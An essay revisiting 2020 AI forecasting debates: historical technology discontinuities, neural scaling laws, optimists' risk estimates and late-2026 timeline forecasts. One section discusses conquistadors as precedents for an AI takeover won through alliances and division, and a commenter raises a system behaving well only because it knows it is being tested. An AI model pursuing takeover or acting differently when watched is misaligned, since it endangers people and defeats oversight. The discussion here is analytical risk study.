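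But their growth looks more like a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. One divided by the cube of the warships' tonnage falls in a nearly straight line, which hits zero in about 1869. On that curve, ships of any size were due by 1869, so the Great Eastern, launched in 1858, could be at most 11 years early. It was 11 years early by tonnage and 13 by weight, which has a slightly different curve. Real ships soon stopped following the hyperbola. The forecaster Nuño Sempere took a third approach in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* and found that a passenger ship longer than the Great Eastern took 41 years to appear.

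The first non-stop transatlantic flight is a different kind of case, because two steady trends combined to produce a jump. In 1919, Alcock and Brown crossed in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the record liner and about 350 years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. Yet aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that liners reached around 1909, so if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. Later improvements in aircraft speed did not affect the crossing record until a plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across.

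Grace suggested that someone could have predicted the similar jump of 1957, when the first intercontinental missile cut the Moscow-to-New York delivery time for a weapon from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A ballistic missile has to fly extremely fast to cover that distance. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so an observer who followed both trends could have seen that delivery time would drop sharply once rockets had the range.

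### The results

AI Impacts found ten events that caused large robust discontinuities:

| Event | Year | Metric | Approximate years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Same | 1,300 |
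| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 350 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | 130 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

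Five more events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, caused moderate robust discontinuities. Another 48 caused discontinuities that were not robust. Thirty-two percent of the trends had at least one large robust discontinuity, though Grace gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another.

The average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large robust discontinuity in any given year, but such jumps accounted for about 14 percent of its total progress. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives a much lower rate, about 0.02 percent, because a few trends include thousands of years with hardly any data.

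An earlier version of the page listed 68 discontinuities, 37 of them large. The April version listed 88, 39 of them large. Nearly all the additions were therefore moderate, and the number of large jumps, which matter most for the argument, barely changed. Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought. This surprised one reader who returned to her post about two years later and had remembered it as showing that discontinuities hardly ever happen, except perhaps for nuclear weapons.

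Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace described this pattern as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards, while people were still trying to deal with the jump.

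Neither of the two AI trends had a substantial discontinuity. The best chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend was two years long. Two cases are too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth.

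### How far to trust the base rate

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions for trends, some through a bounty, and pursued those for which it could find data. It chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the 32 percent figure is closer to an upper limit for similar technologies than to an estimate. The trends also overlap. Four of the ten large robust events came from three measures of speed across the Atlantic. One of those four was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month.

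Later, Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably hadn't been thinking about jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24 percent of the list. He guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8 percent. His sample was fairer than AI Impacts', but his judgments were quicker and relied on much less data.

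An AI Impacts researcher replied that a third might be too low. AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies Sempere considered plausible big discontinuities, and found large robust jumps in three. But using three sevenths instead of a third raises Sempere's estimate only from 8 percent to about 10. The researcher also noted that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, are so broad that one would expect a jump somewhere in them. For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to about 30 percent, but said he had no principled method for this.

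Most of the disagreement is over that last adjustment, because many people expected AI to be unlike other technologies. One argument was that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would bring a lot of progress at once. AI Impacts answered that people had invented many simple things without causing a jump. Another argument was that AI might speed up its own development. AI Impacts doubted that this feedback would be unusually strong, and added that it would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, even if progress eventually became very fast.

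Sempere had suggested that GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a jump. Shah disagreed because OpenAI had spent more money to follow a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's performance improves with its size and training. Any jump would then be in spending, which Shah thought it important to separate from a jump in technology because spending is easier to forecast. He considered an extreme case in which a secret government project had spent about a trillion dollars, 10,000 times the roughly $100 million cost of the largest known projects. Even that project would be slightly less than four years early at the rate AI training had been growing.

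Another commenter replied that several of AI Impacts' historical jumps had also come from sudden spending, and that a model could follow the trend in predicting text but jump ahead in a more important ability, such as writing code. Shah accepted both points. His calculation is reassuring about secret projects only if four years is a small jump. A four-year jump is too small to count under AI Impacts' definition, but losing four years could matter a great deal to people trying to prepare for advanced AI.

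A third commenter thought the distinction nearly useless for AI risk, because with enough hindsight and enough metrics almost anything can look continuous. They suggested asking instead how sudden a change was for the people it affected. For example, European ships may have improved steadily, but that probably didn't help the Aztecs, for whom the ships' arrival was sudden.

### Conquest without a large lead

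Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, had also been thinking about the Aztecs. He had heard Grace, Paul Christiano and others claim that to take over the world, a group would need more power than everyone else combined, so it would have to start out very powerful or grow much faster than its rivals. His response, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), gave three historical cases that seemed to contradict this.

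Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and within about two years he and his local allies had taken the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of the larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, sometimes against enemies with more cannons. Kokotajlo thought the conquerors had better technology, but not overwhelmingly so. If Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. He thought the difference was the conquerors' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience of earlier conquests. An AI might likewise need only a modest advantage, and could win by making allies and turning people against each other.

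Matthew Barnett summarized the post for AN #90 and disagreed with it in his accompanying opinion. In a longer reply, he argued that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war, and may eventually have killed 60 to 90 percent of the population. In Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, Europeans failed to conquer most of the continent until the late nineteenth century. Barnett's lesson for AI was that we should worry about engineered pandemics.

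Kokotajlo answered that disease hadn't helped Afonso, and that Cortés had already killed the emperor and found important allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. He argued that even if disease removed 90 percent of an empire's strength, an invader who had been outnumbered 10,000 to one would still be outnumbered 1,000 to one. Barnett disagreed, arguing that a society that loses 90 percent of its people also loses its chain of command and its harvests, and may hardly function at all. He also thought taking ports was a much smaller achievement than conquering civilizations.

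Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three history books. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave that June, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed. Barnett seems right that the American cases can't show what a small advantage achieves by itself, because too much else was going wrong for the defenders. Afonso's case is better evidence, but it is only one case, and he conquered much less. Kokotajlo is still right on the narrower point that smooth progress doesn't rule out a takeover, particularly if AI itself causes some of the chaos.

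### The same measure applied to AI in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. The research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at that rate, so the new model was at most about four months early by AI Impacts' method. It would have needed a score of more than 309 to be ten years early.

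ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, gives a very different impression. When it launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). AI Impacts' method can't measure how many years early this result came, because the test was new and had no established trend to compare it with.

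The difference comes partly from the metrics. An average over many benchmarks smooths out jumps in any one of them. Scores on a single test can stay near zero while models improve in ways it doesn't measure, then rise quickly once models can start solving it, just as aircraft had no effect on the transatlantic record until 1919. ARC-AGI-3 was also designed around tasks that existing models couldn't do, so scores had plenty of room to rise suddenly. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in its historical data. Individual features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other metrics.

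The ten-year threshold also misses a lot when progress is already fast. Around the time jet-propelled cars appeared, the land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles an hour each year to rising 164, but AI Impacts counted no discontinuity when it treated all the records as one linear trend. An AI trend could accelerate just as sharply through a series of models, each only a few months ahead of schedule, without any of them counting as a discontinuity. Anyone estimating how much time there will be to fix a problem should therefore look at the growth rate as well as the size of each step, and should track the abilities that could cause the problem, including those still too weak to affect any headline score.

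## Scaling laws and forecasts of advanced AI

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports a trend that researchers at OpenAI produced by training many language models of different sizes and comparing their losses. AI Impacts, by contrast, had to reconstruct its trends from scattered records of ships, bridges and explosives. AN #87 led with the OpenAI results a few weeks after the paper appeared.

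### How loss falls with scale

Nearly all the models were transformers, the design behind today's large language models, and they were trained on web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), not counting those that represent words and their positions. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The researchers also varied the models' shape, the length of each passage, and the batch size, which is how much text a model processes before each adjustment to its parameters.

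To calculate the loss, they took the probability a model had given to the token that actually came next, took minus its natural logarithm, and averaged over many tokens. A model that always gives the right token a one in ten chance has a loss of 2.3. When one resource *X* was scarce and the others were plentiful, the loss closely followed a power law:

*L*(*X*) = (*X*₀ / *X*)ᵅ

| Scarce resource | *X*₀ | Exponent *α* | Effect of ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
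|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 0.076 | 16% lower loss | 9,000 times |
| Tokens of training text | 5.4 × 10¹³ | 0.095 | 20% lower loss | 1,500 times |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days | 0.050 | 11% lower loss | 1 million times |

A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and plenty of text, the first formula gives a loss of about 2.30. The model is then about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, which is called a perplexity of 10. With 15 billion parameters, the loss is lower by a factor of 10^0.076, or about 1.19. This is a 16 percent drop, to a loss of about 1.93 and a perplexity of about 7.

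The trends held over six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in compute. A model's shape had little effect on its loss. For example, a wide model with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a narrower one with 48. According to Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, an earlier paper by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues had also found smooth power laws for model size and data, in both image classification and language.

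Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curves flattening, though they noted that they eventually must, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They had no theory to explain the exponents. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues supplied one for the case where data is scarce, in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026). Their formula uses only two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get further apart, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. It closely matched the exponents they measured on two collections of text.

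### Bigger models or more data?

The practical advice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* was to train very large models and stop well before they had finished improving. The reason is in another of its formulas, which adds a term for the number of training steps *S*:

*L*(*N*, *S*) = (*N*₀ / *N*)^0.076 + (2,100 / *S*)^0.76

The first term is the lowest loss a model with *N* parameters can reach, and the second is what it still has to gain from training. Take the model with 1.5 billion parameters after 21,000 steps. Doubling the steps would lower its loss by about 0.07, while doubling its size would lower it by about 0.12. Either change roughly doubles the compute, so the money is better spent on a bigger model. (These are idealized steps with very large batches.)

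For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended training a model about 5.4 times larger on only about 1.9 times as much text. Shah reported in AN #90 that Zhuohan Li, Eric Wallace and colleagues had confirmed the general advice to train large models and stop early. One obstacle was that a very large model doesn't fit in a single processor's memory. Microsoft's ZeRO, also covered in AN #87, splits the model across processors instead of giving each a full copy, so with 64 processors, each needs only 1/64 of the memory.

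Kaplan and colleagues' recommended split of compute between model size and data turned out to be wrong. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, found that the two should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had used about the same compute on 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The error came partly from how Kaplan and colleagues trained their models. Developers usually make the adjustments to a model smaller as a training run nears its end, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

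The correction didn't affect the finding that loss falls smoothly. But it showed that for two years developers had poor advice on how to use more compute, even though they had a good forecast of what it would bring.

### From loss to abilities

Nicholas, who summarized the paper for the newsletter, was very optimistic about language models because they could apparently keep improving just by getting bigger and using more data and compute. He was wary of drawing conclusions about AGI, or even about other narrow kinds of AI, until someone had tested vision, audio and learning from rewards. Researchers have since found many more scaling laws, and the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) covers vision and multimodal models as well as language.

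His caution still applies to individual skills. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that although average loss may follow a smooth curve, performance on single tasks can improve, level off or get worse with scale. They trained a neural network to predict a model's accuracy from its earlier results and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve based on loss. Task performance is therefore fairly predictable, but average loss omits some of the information needed to predict it.

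Meena, a Google chatbot that Matthew Barnett summarized in AN #85 of the Alignment Newsletter, was an early sign that loss did track something people cared about. Its developers trained it on 341 gigabytes of social media conversations and asked people whether its replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. The lower a model's perplexity, the better it scored. Barnett had thought good chatbots would be hard to build because too few conversations were published, and he dropped that view, but he still didn't expect a system to pass a strong Turing test soon. The scoring understated people's lead over Meena because people often give vague replies, and a strong test would use a judge who asks questions designed to reveal a machine.

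A system passed a weaker version of the test five years later. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, describes an experiment in which each judge spent five minutes chatting with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Many judges made small talk, so this wasn't the test Barnett described. He was right that passing his test wasn't close in January 2020, though anyone who took him to mean decades would have been badly wrong.

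In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study and was by then chief science officer at Anthropic, replied with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but wrote that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. He saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, and thought a complete scheme for pacing AI development would have to make up for them.

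Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much of language models' progress loss doesn't capture. It compares reasoning models that anyone can download and whose underlying language models have the same perplexity. Their scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best downloadable reasoning models (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thought far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Nicholas's forecast that language models would keep improving was right, but better prediction of text explains only part of the improvement.

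### Four optimists

The year's first issue, AN #80, was about whether AI would turn out well "by default". In it, Shah summarized AI Impacts' interviews with four people who were fairly hopeful. They were Shah himself, Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, and Adam Gleave, another doctoral student at CHAI. The Alignment Newsletter gave these estimates:

| Interviewee | Estimate of the risk or difficulty | Estimate of when or how AGI arrives |
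|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI risk lowers the expected value of the future by about 10%; a concerted effort could reduce this to 5% | None given |
| Shah | About 90% that AI causes no existential catastrophe without extra work by longtermists (people who put the long-run future first); 70% chance of doom if takeoff is discontinuous | 50% within 20 years |
| Hanson | No probability given; about a hundred people should work on it | Probably centuries away |
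| Gleave | About 10% that safety is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view, in which only designs built on mathematical principles are safe | 10–20% that it needs only small variations on current techniques |

They shared several reasons. They found the traditional arguments for AI risk unconvincing and thought sudden jumps unlikely. They also expected the problem to be easier once there were powerful systems to study, and they expected ordinary machine learning researchers to work on it once the evidence was clear.

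Christiano argued that several things would all have to go wrong for AI to lead to doom. There might be no serious problem, a little effort might be enough to solve whatever problem there is, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems. If each of these had an independent 50 percent chance of saving us, the chance that all three failed would be one in eight. The 50 percent figures are invented to illustrate how someone could take the arguments for doom seriously and still arrive at roughly 10 percent. The three possibilities aren't really independent, though, because a sudden jump in AI ability could leave no time for a little effort or for an agreement.

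Shah's estimate of the risk depended heavily on how likely he thought a discontinuous takeoff was. He put the overall risk at 10 percent and the risk after a discontinuous takeoff at 70 percent, so he can't have given discontinuous takeoff more than about a one in seven chance, even if he thought a gradual one was perfectly safe. He was very unsure of the 70 percent figure because he found it hard to imagine such a world. He also expected AI systems up to perhaps ten times as intelligent as people to use concepts that people could understand, which would make them easier to oversee. People could then delegate the problem of still more powerful AI to these systems.

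Hanson doubted the problem was urgent. He thought intelligence was a large collection of modest tools that people would have to find one at a time, and that the current boom looked like earlier ones that had come to little. He also thought safety work would be far more effective once there was a concrete design to study. Shah agreed with most of this but suspected that a few basic abilities, such as learning from other people's knowledge, underlie almost everything people do. Once AI reached roughly human level in those, it would "suddenly" beat people at many tasks, even if the underlying progress had been steady.

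Gleave also found the usual arguments weak, but saw a simpler case for safety research. Some organizations were trying hard to build AGI, it would transform the world if they succeeded, and the field was doing little careful engineering to make its systems reliable. He said he would worry more if there were an arms race, or solid evidence for speculative dangers such as models that develop goals of their own.

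### Objections to the optimists

Christiano started from the idea that few things can each reduce the future's expected value by 10 percent, because otherwise there would be no value left. A commenter asked why we should assume the future has much value. The reply was that some possible worlds are fragile, with perhaps a hundred such dangers, and others are robust. A hundred successive cuts of 10 percent leave less than a hundredth of 1 percent of the original value. Nearly all the expected value is therefore in the robust worlds, so our decisions should focus on them.

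Another commenter objected that even if most of the value is in robust worlds, that doesn't make us more likely to live in one. If half of all worlds are fragile, we have an even chance of living in a fragile one, however little value it has. Similarly, if you fall from a 90-story building, you will almost certainly hit the ground, even though most of your remaining expected value is in the cases where there happens to be a net. Someone else pointed out that if robust worlds turn out well whatever we do, we should concentrate on the fragile ones.

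This objection seems right. Christiano's starting point may be a good guide to which worlds we should try to improve, but it is no reason to feel safe. His points about how the danger might be averted support optimism better, because they are at least about what is likely to happen.

The other main dispute was over whether researchers would really solve the problems they found. One commenter expected superficial fixes, citing image generators. Around 2014, researchers switched to a method that made sharper pictures but could fail to produce whole categories of image. The old measure of quality would have revealed this, but they adopted new measures and patched the method for years without closing the gap. Shah answered that people who want attractive pictures may not care about the missing ones. He doubted that anyone would ignore extremely compelling evidence that any system above a certain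 size would kill everyone. He said that companies still deploy biased systems because the harm is smaller than the benefit, and that nobody thinks they have solved bias.

Shah's answer depends on getting compelling evidence in time. Another commenter noted that a system might behave well during testing because it knows it is being tested. A few people who don't accept the evidence might also be enough to build something dangerous. Someone else replied that this argument assumed a sudden takeoff, which Shah had set aside. Shah said he agreed more with the argument if takeoff was sudden.

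Shah and the other commenter then debated at length whether a sudden takeoff could happen by luck. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on an automated search through network designs and finds AGI, although no earlier search had come close. Shah asked why nobody would have tried a $10 million search first. In a random search, ten times as many attempts give at most ten times the chance of success, and something nearly as good should turn up earlier. For example, if designs have quality scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 100 averages 0.990 and the best of 1,000 averages 0.999. The other commenter replied that a search can follow a new path and get lucky. That is possible, but the smooth curves in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* fit Shah's view better. Those curves cover only loss, though, and a dangerous ability could still appear quite quickly.

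### Forecasts in late 2026

Most people's forecasts since then have been too cautious. Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

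Todd thought he had gone wrong partly by expecting a recent acceleration to fade. He had also misread low scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. This resembles Shah's point about tasks that AI seems to master suddenly. Hanson's comparison with earlier booms has held up badly, although Todd and most other forecasters were right that there would be no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

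In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much more dramatic forecast for the AI Futures Project. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

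The change was mainly due to a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. The report estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. Simple extrapolations now put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

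Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings but thought people were reading too much into them. The report is about automating AI research, so anyone who thinks progress elsewhere will be slow because it needs data from outside AI research has no reason to change their mind. Tadepalli also suspected that Anthropic had sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments. Both points are good, and the first applies mainly to the forecast of AI that beats experts at everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent.

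Even Erdil's figure is far from Hanson's estimate of centuries. Shah's estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by about 2039 looks much better, though it may be too slow. Gleave doubted that small variations on the techniques of 2019 would be enough, and it is harder to say whether he was right. Today's systems still begin with a language model trained to predict text, but Ivanov found gains at the same perplexity, which suggests that much of the recent progress, at least in open models, came from later stages of training.

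Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has become much more alarmed. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he spoke as a private citizen and gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, there could be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He thinks there is a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

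The 10 percent in AN #80 was the share of the future's value lost to AI risk over all time, so it isn't directly comparable with a 10 percent chance of takeover in a single year. But the change is still large. Christiano had said that evidence from more powerful systems was the main thing that could change his mind. He now wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and he doesn't think any current approach alone has a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence. His remaining hope, much like Shah's in 2020, is that AI systems will help find the solution, but they may have to do so while progress is at its fastest.
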